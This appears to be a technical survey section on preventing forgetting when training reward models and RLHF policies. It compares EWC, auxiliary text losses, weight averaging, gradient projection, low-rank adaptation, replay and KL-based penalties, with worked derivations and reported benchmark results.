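EWC needs to know how strongly each weight affects the old predictions. For a reward model, the prediction is which of two answers wins. Let d be the first answer's score minus the second's, and p = sigmoid(d) the probability that the first one wins. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to a weight θ_i is (1 − p) · ∂d/∂θ_i if the first answer wins and −p · ∂d/∂θ_i if the second does. Squaring each and averaging over the two outcomes, which have probabilities p and 1 − p, gives

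p(1 − p)² · (∂d/∂θ_i)² + (1 − p)p² · (∂d/∂θ_i)² = p(1 − p) · (∂d/∂θ_i)²

The Fisher information F_i is the average, over the old pairs, of p(1 − p) times the squared derivative of the reward gap with respect to weight i. When the model is undecided, p is 0.5 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. When the gap is 4, p is 0.982 and the factor is about 0.018. If the two gaps are equally sensitive to a weight, the undecided pair adds about 14 times as much to the weight's protection.

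For very small changes, this is sensible, because a nearly certain prediction hardly moves when the gap changes slightly. But later training can make large changes, and EWC extrapolates to these from small ones. Suppose the gap changes in proportion to the change in the weights and goes from 4 to −4, reversing the ranking. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is 0.57, about the same as for moving an undecided pair's gap from 0 to 2.1. The actual KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 3.86.

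The next table compares how strongly three remedies pull an old gap back towards 4, measured by the slope of each loss with respect to the gap.

| Current gap | EWC | Replay | Gap distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 4 |
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 8 |

λ sets the overall size of the values in each column, so the important comparison is how they change. Replay has little effect while the ranking is secure and a much stronger one when the ranking is at risk, because each step uses the model's current prediction. EWC can't respond in this way because it computes its weights once, before the new training begins. A larger λ would protect the confident pairs better, but it would also restrict changes to undecided pairs, where the developer may want the model to learn.

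A common shortcut in EWC implementations makes the problem worse by using only the label in the data instead of averaging over both outcomes. If the label agrees with the model, the factor becomes (1 − p)², which is 0.0003 for a gap of 4. A simple alternative would be to drop the factor and weight each parameter by the average of (∂d/∂θ_i)². This would protect all gaps equally, as gap distillation does, but only for small changes. It would still require old pairs to compute the derivatives.

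### Keeping the language-model head

Yang and colleagues tried to protect the inherited features directly. Most reward models discard the language model's head, the final layer that produces word probabilities. Yang and colleagues kept it beside the new scoring layer and trained both on the same features:

loss = (1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

The text loss trains the model to assign a high probability to the preferred response in each comparison. It is close to the SFT loss and needs no data beyond the comparisons. The idea is that features that are still useful for generating text should also help the model judge unfamiliar responses.

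Yang and colleagues also motivated their method theoretically by considering a reward model that must fit the comparisons while an adversary trains a policy to exploit it. Under certain assumptions, the best reward model minimises the usual loss plus a DPO loss and an SFT loss. When they tested the two extra terms separately, the SFT version was the most stable. It also uses less memory than the DPO version because it needs no reference policy.

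The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small open model. The models trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset, which has separate comparisons for testing. HHH-Alignment tests judgements about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on prompts and responses that differ from those in Unified-Feedback.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 training pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 training pairs | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 training pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 training pairs |
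|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| With SFT text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.7 |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data and with fewer comparisons. Freezing the features prevents any distortion, but it gave the worst results in every column, evidently because the reward model needs to change its features to learn preferences.

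The text loss helped less consistently on other tests. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, it raised the score of the larger Mistral 7B model from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 training pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, one version of the Gemma model trained on the larger dataset scored 65.2 with the text loss and 65.3 without it. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgements about conversations, the ensemble scored 73.7 and the text loss 73.4 when both used the larger dataset.

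Better reward models also led to better policies. Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and used those labels to train other reward models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. When they ran PPO with the ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the trained models' scores kept rising. With reward models trained using the text loss, both scores rose together. The advantage remained when they reversed a quarter of the labels.

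These experiments trained each model once and tested it on unfamiliar data. They don't establish why the text loss works. It may preserve old features, as intended, or it may only stop the model from overfitting the comparisons, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate benefit. Measuring how well the features predict ordinary text before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

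More recent reward models give the language-model head a larger role. Wu's survey describes generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer, and semi-scalar ones, which have one head for the critique and another for the score. By 2025 generative models had become more popular, partly because they can reason before they judge. Training them still exercises their ability to write, which may protect the language features in the same way, but the advantages Wu lists are reasoning and detailed feedback, not retention.

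### Averaging reward models

Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaging for reward models in early 2024. Their method, WARM, trains several models on the same comparisons, with different settings and data orders, and averages their weights. Some of the models also start from different checkpoints of the same SFT run. Before training each full model, Ramé and colleagues train the new scoring layer on frozen features. This reduces the distortion from a random layer and makes the averaged model more likely to work.

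The WARM paper tested its method on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, using preferences from a large language model. A policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The same kind of language model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so the win rate is a better measure of agreement with the labeller than of quality to a human reader. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed over-optimisation but didn't improve the best result.

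WARM needs only one model after training, while an ensemble has to run every model and average their scores. WARM is also less likely to memorise labelling mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, weight-averaged models fitted the wrong labels less closely than ensembles did and were more accurate on summaries from new policies.

They explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns some features and misses others. If a share p of the runs learn a feature, an ensemble gives it weight p, while an averaged model gives it weight p². The weight is squared because averaging shrinks both the feature and the scoring layer's use of it by a factor of p. A feature learned from noise in one run therefore has almost no weight in the averaged model.

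This is less reassuring for a reward model trained in sequence. Suppose a developer averages the weights of an old reward model and its successor, and only the old one still uses a particular feature, such as whether an answer is accurate. In the simplified model, an ensemble would keep that feature at half strength, but the averaged model would keep it at a quarter. If only one of four models still used the feature, the figures would be a quarter and a sixteenth. The mechanism that removes noise can therefore also weaken a ranking that only the old model retains.

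Wolf and colleagues extended the idea to successive rounds. They tried using only the latest reward model, averaging the weights or the scores of all the models so far, and taking the lowest score any model gave an answer. In their experiments, combining the comparison data worked much better than any of these methods, so combining models looks like a weaker substitute for keeping the data.

Taking the lowest score also has a less obvious weakness, which is that the result can change when a constant is added to all of one model's scores, even though that model's preferences stay the same. Suppose an old model scores two answers 10 and 11, and a new one scores them 2 and 0. The lowest scores are 2 and 0, so the old model's preference for the second answer has no effect. If the old model had scored them −10 and −9 instead, those would be the lowest scores, and the new model's preference would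 have no effect. Developers can avoid this by first subtracting each model's average score for the prompt.

A more reliable reward model may lead the policy to forget more. Ramé and colleagues found that the best KL penalty was weaker with WARM than with a single reward model, and the best policies were further from their starting point. The summaries improved, but a policy that moves further may also lose more of its other abilities, which tests on summarisation alone can't rule out.

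### Projection and low-rank updates

In *HPSv3++* (2026), researchers did train a reward model in sequence, though for images. The original model, HPSv3, scores how well a picture suits a text prompt. Most of its training pictures came from older image generators, so its scores were less reliable for pictures from newer ones. The researchers trained it further on about 191,000 human comparisons of pictures from a newer generator, with beauty and faithfulness to the prompt judged separately.

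To protect the old rankings, they used a version of orthogonal gradient descent. At each step they compute the gradient g_new on a batch of new comparisons and g_ref on a batch of old ones. If g_new · g_ref is positive, the new update also helps with the old batch, and they leave it alone. Otherwise they replace it with

g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) · g_ref

This removes the part of the update that would increase the loss on the old batch, at least for a small step. The basic method described earlier stores a set of protected directions, whereas this one computes a single new direction each time. It therefore needs the old comparisons throughout training. These are the accuracies in per cent:

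| Model | Old comparisons | New, beauty | New, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After training with projection | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |

Projection training started from the model in the middle row. The model lost only 1.1 points on the old comparisons and gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new ones. But part of these gains made up for losses from changing the base model. On beauty, the final score was almost the same as the original model's.

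The experiment also can't show how much the projection helped, because the researchers didn't report a run with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained for a single pass over the data at a very low learning rate, 0.0000005, so the model might have kept its rankings without projection. Ordinary replay, which adds the old batches to the loss, would have been another useful comparison, since projection already requires storing and processing those batches.

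The projection probably has a modest effect, because it removes only one direction from an update to billions of weights. If the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.1, the remaining update is 99.5% as long as the original. The gradient for each pair is also multiplied by 1 − p, so old pairs that the model ranks confidently contribute little to g_ref and, as with EWC, get the least protection.

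A later training stage in the same project raised accuracy on the old comparisons to 86.7%. That stage used pictures from several generators and gave the reward model information about the generator's quality and the stage of RL training, so the gain provides little evidence about projection. The spread of a reward model's scores across different pictures for the same prompt may help to detect forgetting without labels. Training with projection doubled this spread for the new generator, from 2.79 to 5.63, while the spread for an older one barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.65. A falling spread on old responses could be a sign that a reward model no longer distinguishes between them, but it wouldn't reveal a model that scores them far apart in the wrong order.

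A shrinking spread matters for GRPO in particular, because its updates stay full-sized even when the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

The evidence for low-rank adaptation comes from robotics. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) adapted small reward networks to new preferences, such as closing a drawer from a particular side, and called the loss of the original task "catastrophic reward forgetting". They froze the original weights and trained a rank-16 correction on 20 to 400 comparisons. In all 12 simulated settings, robots trained with this reward did better on the original task than robots whose reward model had been fully fine-tuned. In eight settings they also did better on the new preference, although results varied considerably between runs.

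In the exceptions, low-rank adaptation kept more of the original task but learned the new preference less well. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, it scored 3,576 on the original task, compared with 2,971 for full fine-tuning, but −94 on the new preference, compared with −18. Marta and colleagues also found that low-rank adaptation kept more of the original task than training on old and new comparisons together in 11 of the 12 settings, even though it used no old data. These networks had only three hidden layers of 256 units, and the preferences were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to a reward model with billions of weights and many thousands of human comparisons.

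None of these language-model experiments involved training a reward model on one set of preferences, continuing on another and then retesting the old rankings. Yang and colleagues trained each reward model once, Ramé and colleagues trained theirs in parallel on the same data, and Wolf and colleagues started again from the base model each round. For sequential training, these papers therefore offer no direct test of replay, gap distillation, EWC, gradient projection, low-rank adaptation, the text loss or averaging old and new weights.

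Developers who still have all their comparisons can often avoid forgetting by training a new reward model on the full set, as Wolf and colleagues did. This takes more computation each round, but there are far fewer comparisons than pretraining texts. Sequential training matters more to someone who inherits a reward model without its data. They can still use low-rank adaptation or averaging with the old weights, which need no old comparisons. They can also use gap distillation, which needs only responses for the old model to score.

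## How can old data be replayed while the policy is being optimised?

Even an accurate reward model can't protect abilities that the training prompts never exercise. Replay in RLHF puts old text, old prompts, or the policy's own earlier answers back into training.

| Form of replay | What developers keep | What grades it | How far off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss on old text | The text, or an old model that can generate it | Nothing, because the text is itself the target | Often far, but the loss doesn't assume on-policy data |
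| Old prompts, answered afresh | The prompts and a working reward | The current reward model or a program | Not at all |
| Stored answers with their old scores | Prompts, answers, scores, and each token's probability when the policy sampled it | The reward in use at the time | Further with every update |

PPO-ptx, the InstructGPT variant that mixes in pretraining text, uses the imitation loss. Having the policy generate new answers to old prompts is ordinary RLHF on a wider set of prompts.

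### Reusing stored answers

Stored answers cause the most technical trouble, because policy-gradient methods assume that the current policy wrote the answers it learns from. The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance ratio,

π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x)

where π_then is the policy that wrote the answer. Suppose the current policy gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability 2% higher than the old policy did. The ratio is then 1.02^500, or about 20,000, and this one answer swamps the rest of the batch. Many methods therefore correct each token separately. As *REVO* (2026) points out, that accounts for the choice of each token but not for the changed chance of reaching that point in the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that most training still discards answers after a few updates.

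Several groups have successfully reused answers over short periods. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) combines new answers with recent ones from a buffer in each batch, using an importance ratio for each token. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete stored answers beyond a certain age and add others to a full set of new ones, favouring stored answers with large advantages. Their method beat ordinary GRPO on five maths benchmarks.

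*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) generated eight answers to each maths prompt and trained a model only on those. With batches of 32, the model was updated 1,259 times and averaged 44.2 over five benchmarks. With batches of 256, it was updated 157 times and averaged 41.9. The extra updates evidently helped more than the increasingly outdated answers hurt, though other runs showed that occasionally generating new answers still helped.

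These methods reuse recent answers to the current task to save computation. Answers from before an RLHF stage would be far staler, and their scores may come from a reward model that developers have since replaced, which may have used a different scale. Rescoring the old answers with the new reward model would put the scores on the same scale, but the answers would still be stale.

### Old prompts without a reliable reward

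Generating new answers to old prompts avoids training on stale ones, but the new answers have to be scored. A program can check maths answers or code throughout training. Many skills learned in pretraining can't be checked this way, including translation, summarising and writing in different styles. A reward model can score any answer, but its scores are unreliable if the comparisons it was trained on didn't cover the subject.

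Replay can therefore be harmful as well as useless in some cases. A reward model that cannot assess the quality of French may still give higher scores to longer or more hedged French answers. Because GRPO makes full-sized updates from even small score differences, replaying French prompts could damage the policy's French more than leaving them out would. Developers can check for this beforehand by testing whether the reward model scores known good translations above bad ones.

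Replaying a few prompts can be effective where the score used to choose them is reliable. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on maths after they had finished a navigation task. Each copy replayed 80 navigation prompts, either those with the highest "contrastive scores", those with the lowest, or a random selection. High scores tended to mark prompts where the model had improved most. The copy that replayed the highest-scoring prompts kept the most accuracy on both earlier tasks and learned the maths about as well as the others. But the copy with the lowest-scoring prompts also beat random selection on navigation, so the score is only a rough guide to which prompts are worth keeping.

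Replaying old human comparisons also avoids the problem, because the data already include the judgements. *COPR* (2024) trained a model on successive preference tasks and combined replay with a regularisation term. Its measure of forgetting was 0.041 with 1% of the old data, 0.022 with 2% and 0.019 with 10%, so most of the benefit came from the increase from 1% to 2%.

There is less evidence from RLHF with PPO. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) selected some data for PPO and some for rehearsing old knowledge. They report steadier training, higher rewards and better win rates, but these results mainly measure success at the RLHF task and give little evidence of which older abilities the model kept.

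### Why replay does different things in SFT and RL

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a mathematical account of replay using two kinds of behaviour, old and new. The ideal model is a mixture:

target = α · p_old + (1 − α) · p_new

The model being trained is also a mixture, but its share of old behaviour is s instead of α. In the simplest version, the model can already produce both behaviours perfectly, and training changes only s, which is 0 when the old behaviour is completely forgotten.

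SFT on new examples alone leads there. If the two behaviours don't overlap, the loss is −log(1 − s), which is smallest when s is zero. Any probability left on old behaviour is wasted, because no example rewards it. If old examples make up a share λ of the data, the loss becomes

−λ · log s − (1 − λ) · log(1 − s)

plus a constant, and its minimum is at s = λ. Replay changes the optimum, and the model keeps exactly the share of old behaviour that the data contain. The old samples have to be in the training data, though. Blending old behaviour into the model's outputs instead leaves the trained part just as forgetful.

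RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(model || target), which is zero at s = α. The optimum therefore already includes the old behaviour, and replay doesn't need to add it. However, a finite batch can miss the old behaviour entirely. If old behaviour has a probability of 0.02, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it with probability 0.98^64, or about 0.27, and the update is then computed only from new behaviour.

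The remedy in the paper draws a share λ of each batch from p_old and gives every sample the weight

model(y) / ((1 − λ) · model(y) + λ · p_old(y))

With λ = 0.1, old behaviour makes up 11.8% of the samples, and the chance that a batch contains none of it falls to about 0.0003. The average batch has 7.6 old samples with a weight of 0.17 each, for a total weight of 1.28. Without replay, the average batch has 64 × 0.02 = 1.28 old samples at full weight, so replay leaves the average influence of old behaviour unchanged but spreads it more evenly over the batches. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − λ), here 1.11, so a single sample can't dominate as it could in the earlier example. Developers need to know how likely each sample is under the old distribution, which in practice means keeping the old model.

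All of this assumes that the target already includes the old behaviour. An appendix to the paper shows how a reward could guarantee that, by giving higher scores to whatever the reference policy underrepresents relative to the target. An ordinary reward model doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, a one-point lead at β = 0.2 left the lower-scoring answer with only 0.7% of the probability. If that answer represents the old behaviour, correctly weighted replay would help the policy settle at 0.7% rather than return it to 50%. If the reference policy has already lost the old behaviour completely, the optimum doesn't contain it either. Without a KL penalty, the optimum keeps only the higher-scoring answer.

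The theory also doesn't model prompts, which limits how far it applies to RLHF. It covers two ways of answering that compete for the same probability, such as blunt and polite replies to one question. But translation can disappear from RLHF batches simply because nobody included translation prompts. Sampling more answers to the existing prompts won't bring it back, so translation prompts have to be added. Adding them changes which prompts the objective averages over, which means that in RLHF this kind of replay does change the optimum.

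### RECAP

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on models that take images and text. The researchers first compared public reasoning models with the models they were trained from, on six tests of skills such as perception, text recognition and coping with distorted images. The reasoning models generally did worse, but MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception. Its developers had combined learned rewards with programmatic checks across many kinds of task. Phan and colleagues suspect this mixture protected the model, but the details of the mixture aren't public.

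They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO for 500 steps on about 70,000 reasoning problems. Their replay method, RECAP, added data from two other sources. In the first, the policy located described objects in pictures, and a program scored how well its box overlapped the correct one. The second was a set of text-recognition examples, trained with an ordinary imitation loss. RECAP thus replays data through both reinforcement learning and imitation, and none of its rewards is learned.

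The different losses and rewards need weights, and RECAP adjusts these during training:

1. For each objective k, record the loss over the last 20 steps. Until 20 steps have passed, every weight is 1.
2. Divide the mean of the older ten losses by the mean of the recent ten. This is the convergence rate, c_k.
3. Divide the spread of the 20 losses by the sum of the two means. This is the instability, i_k.
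4. Set the weight to K · exp((c_k + i_k)/T) / Σ exp((c_j + i_j)/T), where K is the number of objectives and T is 5.

The weights average 1, and the policy trains on the weighted mean of the losses. The table shows some of the results. All training runs lasted 500 steps, and only the one in the fourth row used a KL penalty.

| Training | LISA (locating objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | MathVerse (maths with diagrams) |
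|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 | 40.74 |
| Equal sampling of sources, fixed weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 | 36.07 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 29.59 | 33.98 |
| Sampling in proportion to dataset size | 66.80 | 37.60 | 31.39 | 34.75 |
| Replay data limited to half the reasoning data | 64.82 | 35.49 | 31.91 | 37.58 |
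| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 | 40.83 |

Every kind of replay brought the LISA score back to about 65 or higher, but the simpler kinds lost part of the reasoning gain. RECAP kept both the LISA score and the reasoning gain. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model and verifiable rewards only, RECAP also matched or beat MoDoMoDo on all six benchmarks. MoDoMoDo trains extra models to find the best fixed mixture.

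Phan and colleagues' rule gives more weight to objectives whose loss is falling, although they say it favours objectives that are slow to converge. An objective whose average loss has halved scores about 2.2, a steady one scores 1, and one whose loss has doubled scores about 0.7. An old ability that is getting worse therefore receives less weight than one that is holding steady, which is the wrong way round for preventing forgetting.

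The rule also changes the weights only slightly at T = 5. Late in training, the convergence rates were near 1 and the largest instability was about 0.3, so the heaviest objective had only about 6% more weight than the lightest. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain a lead of almost five points over equal weights on MathVerse. Repeated runs would show how much of that lead is due to chance.

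The forgetting was also narrow. Reasoning training alone raised scores on seven of the nine benchmarks and lowered them only on LISA and, slightly, OCRBench. The replay data covered the skills these two test, locating objects and reading text. So the experiment supports replay for losses that developers anticipate, but offers little evidence about abilities they didn't think to include. Replay also shortened the average reasoning text from 67 words per question to 27. Phan and colleagues count this as a saving, but in RLHF it could be an unwanted change in style.

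### Text generated by the old model

Developers who can't list a model's abilities, or don't have its pretraining data, can use the old model to generate the replay text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model first to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort digits, and finally to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of its earlier tasks before each new stage, forgetting disappeared.

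They tried the same approach on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Starting from only the marker that opens a document, the instruction-tuned model still produced text like its pretraining data, including a medical article, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues added a replay loss in one of two forms. One was the imitation loss, and the other was

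average over replay text of KL(p_old || p_new)

for each next token. They also compared the model's own text with pretraining data from OLMo 3, a different model.

The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science tests with either source of text. The imitation loss was more sensitive to the source. With OLMo's data, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, perhaps because it had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution. Copying PPO-ptx without the original pretraining data may therefore work badly, because the model would have to imitate another project's text, though that text may still work well for comparing the old and new models with a KL loss.

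The imitation loss estimates the KL loss when computed on the model's own text, as in Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment. It is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only correct one, while the KL loss uses the old model's probabilities for every possible token.

Replay also needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it with little. Even with replay, it couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Most of their experiments used models of about this size, and all used supervised fine-tuning, so the near-perfect retention may not carry over to RLHF.

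If a policy has already been through RLHF, it matters which model generates the replay text. Li, Shi and colleagues found that preference-trained models repeat long passages across their answers. Replaying text from such a policy would preserve its narrow habits along with its abilities, and would rarely include text that RLHF had made unlikely. A developer who wants to protect earlier abilities should sample from the reference policy, or from the base model if SFT had already narrowed the responses. The three Llama samples suggest that prompting without the chat format can still produce more varied text, but they are too few to measure how much variety is left.

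Sampling from the finished policy makes more sense when the aim is to keep what RLHF taught. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model that had already been post-trained. The developers mixed text generated by the unmodified model with some of the original post-training data, partly to retain instruction following and conversation.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a filter. After each stage, the latest model answers all the old prompts, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones join the next stage's training data. If the scorer were a reward model, keeping the highest-scoring answers would push the policy further towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A single ranking over all prompts could also drop whole subjects without good reason, because reward scores are only comparable within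 a prompt. Choosing the best answer to each prompt would avoid the second problem but not the first.

### The cost of each form

Generating answers usually takes the most compute. Fresh answers to old prompts take as much compute as answers to new ones, so if a quarter of each batch is old prompts, the policy generates a third more answers for the same number of new prompts. Filling half of each batch with stored answers instead halves the generation. The old model can generate its replay text once, before training starts. Marek and colleagues generally used one replay example for every four new ones, which keeps the extra training modest, whereas PPO-ptx needed eight pretraining examples for each response.

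Storage matters much less, except with the KL loss. A hundred thousand answers of 500 tokens, with a probability for each token, take up about 400 megabytes. But the KL loss requires the old model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. With 128,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, that comes to 256 gigabytes per million tokens of text. It's more practical to keep the old model loaded and run it again, and RLHF with a KL penalty already has the reference policy in memory.

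Imitation requires no grading, and grading stored answers takes little work unless the reward model has changed. Scoring fresh answers with the reward model takes little compute compared with generating them. Grading becomes expensive when the reward model can't judge an old ability, because developers then have to collect new human comparisons. For translation, that means paying labelers who read both languages.

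## Which penalties keep the policy close to its old behaviour?

Replay requires old prompts or text throughout training. Developers can avoid this by penalizing differences between the policy and an earlier version of it. How well this protects old abilities depends on which prompts they use to measure the differences and which earlier version they choose.

### Drift on new prompts and on old ones

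RLHF with PPO already limits movement in two ways. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference policy, and PPO's clipped ratio compares it with the slightly older policy that generated the latest responses. Both use the current training prompts. Forgetting depends more directly on a third quantity, the drift on old prompts:

average over old prompts x of KL(π_old(· | x) || π(· | x))

where π_old is the policy before the new training.

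PPO's clipping does little to limit this drift, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. With the usual clipping range, PPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. But if the probability grows by 20% in each of ten batches, a token that started at 1% ends above 6%. The KL penalty does measure drift over the whole run, but only on the training prompts.

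*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that this mismatch explains why the KL penalty is poor at preventing forgetting. The paper also credits Shenfeld and colleagues with the view that the penalty partly explains RL's low forgetting. However, Shenfeld and colleagues made a different claim. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and they found that KL measured on the new task after training predicted forgetting.

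### How much loss a given drift allows

The earlier bound on old-task losses used the KL of a whole response. *RL Forgets!* also gives a version for single tokens:

loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H/2 · mean token KL)

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. The mean token KL is KL(π_old || π) averaged over old prompts and token positions in responses sampled from the old policy.

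The proof has three steps. First, the average reward can't change by more than B times the total variation between the old and new distributions over responses. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(KL/2). Third, the KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at its tokens, or H times their mean.

If B is 1 and H is 500, the bound allows a loss of 0.16 at a mean token KL of 0.0001, and a loss of 1.0, the maximum possible, at 0.004. With the 2,048-token limit in the paper's experiments, a KL of about 0.001 is enough to make the bound useless.

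The bound can still be nearly tight. Suppose a model's accuracy on an old task falls from 60% to 50%, and nothing else about its answers changes. The KL is then 0.020 nats per answer, or 0.00004 per token for 500-token answers, and the bound allows a loss of 10.03 points, compared with a true loss of 10. But if the model instead rewords its answers throughout without changing their meaning, the KL can be hundreds of times larger with no loss, because KL measures every change in the text, including those that don't affect the reward.

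The direction of the KL doesn't matter much here. Total variation is symmetric, so the reverse KL on old prompts would give a bound of the same form.

Developers who still have the old prompts can directly add the KL on those prompts to the RLHF objective, as in the KL form of replay that Marek and colleagues tested. A penalty on the weights is for developers who can't keep the prompts.

### From KL to a Fisher penalty

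The old-prompt KL leads directly to a penalty of the EWC type. Let K(θ) be the mean token KL on old prompts when the policy has weights θ. At the old weights K is zero, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero too. For small changes, K therefore depends on its curvature:

K(θ) ≈ ½ · Σ F_ij · (θ_i − θ_old,i) · (θ_j − θ_old,j)

summed over all pairs of weights. The numbers F_ij form the Fisher information matrix. For billions of weights this matrix is far too large to store, so EWC keeps only the entries where i equals j:

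K(θ) ≈ ½ · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

This ignores cases where changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other. The remaining F_i is the average of

(∂ log π(token | prompt and text so far) / ∂θ_i)²

over old prompts, over text written by the old policy, and over next tokens drawn from the old policy. The last two averages are what distinguish this from EWC in supervised learning, which *RL Forgets!* describes as using fixed pairs of inputs and labels.

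A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the old policy chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, and a weight raises the log-odds of A one for one. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Sampling from the policy gives

F = 0.9 · 0.1² + 0.1 · 0.9² = 0.09

which is the true curvature. If the dataset's label is always A, the result is 0.01, and if it is always B, the result is 0.81. Fixed labels therefore give a value nine times too small or nine times too large, depending on whether the policy agrees with them. In RLHF the prompts have no labels to begin with, so sampling is the natural choice as well as the correct one.

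Estimating F_i this way requires old prompts, responses from the old policy, and a backward pass through the model for each sample. Developers can delete the prompts afterwards, which helps when privacy or licensing prevents them from keeping the data. F_i doesn't include the reward, so the penalty preserves the old policy's mistakes as strongly as its skills. The penalty also becomes inaccurate for large parameter changes, as it does for a reward model.

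### Continual policy optimisation

The method in *RL Forgets!*, called continual policy optimisation (CPO), avoids estimating the Fisher information. It assumes that the weights that moved most while the policy learned a task are the important ones for that task. For a sequence of tasks it works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with ordinary reinforcement learning. No weight has any protection yet.
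2. Measure how far each weight moved during that task.
3. In each weight matrix or vector, mark the weights that moved furthest as protected. The researchers marked 2.5% in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 10% in a model with 2 billion.
4. Train on the next task with the added penalty (λ/n) · Σ |θ_i − θ_prev,i|, where the sum covers the n protected weights, θ_prev holds the weights at the end of the previous task, and λ is 100.
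5. Repeat from step 2. New weights join the protected set and none leave it.

The argument for using movement is that, under simplified assumptions, a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to C_i · F_i, where F_i is its Fisher information. C_i depends on how consistently the updates push weight i in one direction and on how noisy they are. If C_i is similar for all weights, those that moved most also have the highest Fisher information. An appendix shows that CPO can still work when C_i varies, provided enough of the important weights have a high C_i.

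However, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. A weight with gradients ten times larger therefore doesn't move ten times as far. Movement may still be a useful signal, but the proof doesn't show that it ranks weights by Fisher information in these runs.

### CPO on five vision-language tasks

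The researchers built the MRCL benchmark from five tasks that combine images and text: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025 that the starting model found difficult, because they suspected that older tests hide forgetting. A model may retain a skill more easily if it saw similar questions in pretraining.

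The models learned the tasks in that order. All rewards were verifiable, with partial credit for correct steps on the grid and a deduction for answers under 20 words. CPO builds on GSPO, which is similar to GRPO but clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B in per cent. The last column is the average of 11 scores on other benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 59.50.

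| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Difference | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | −22.47 | 44.89 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | −10.88 | 53.09 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | −6.52 | Not reported |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | −14.14 | 50.90 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | −2.41 | 64.30 |

CPO learned almost as much as GSPO and kept nearly all of what it learned. The difference is clearest on grid navigation, where GSPO fell from 85.85% to 43.20% after three more tasks, while CPO fell from 83.64% to 73.71%. The SFT figures are less comparable because the SFT models trained on answers alone and answered test questions without reasoning first.

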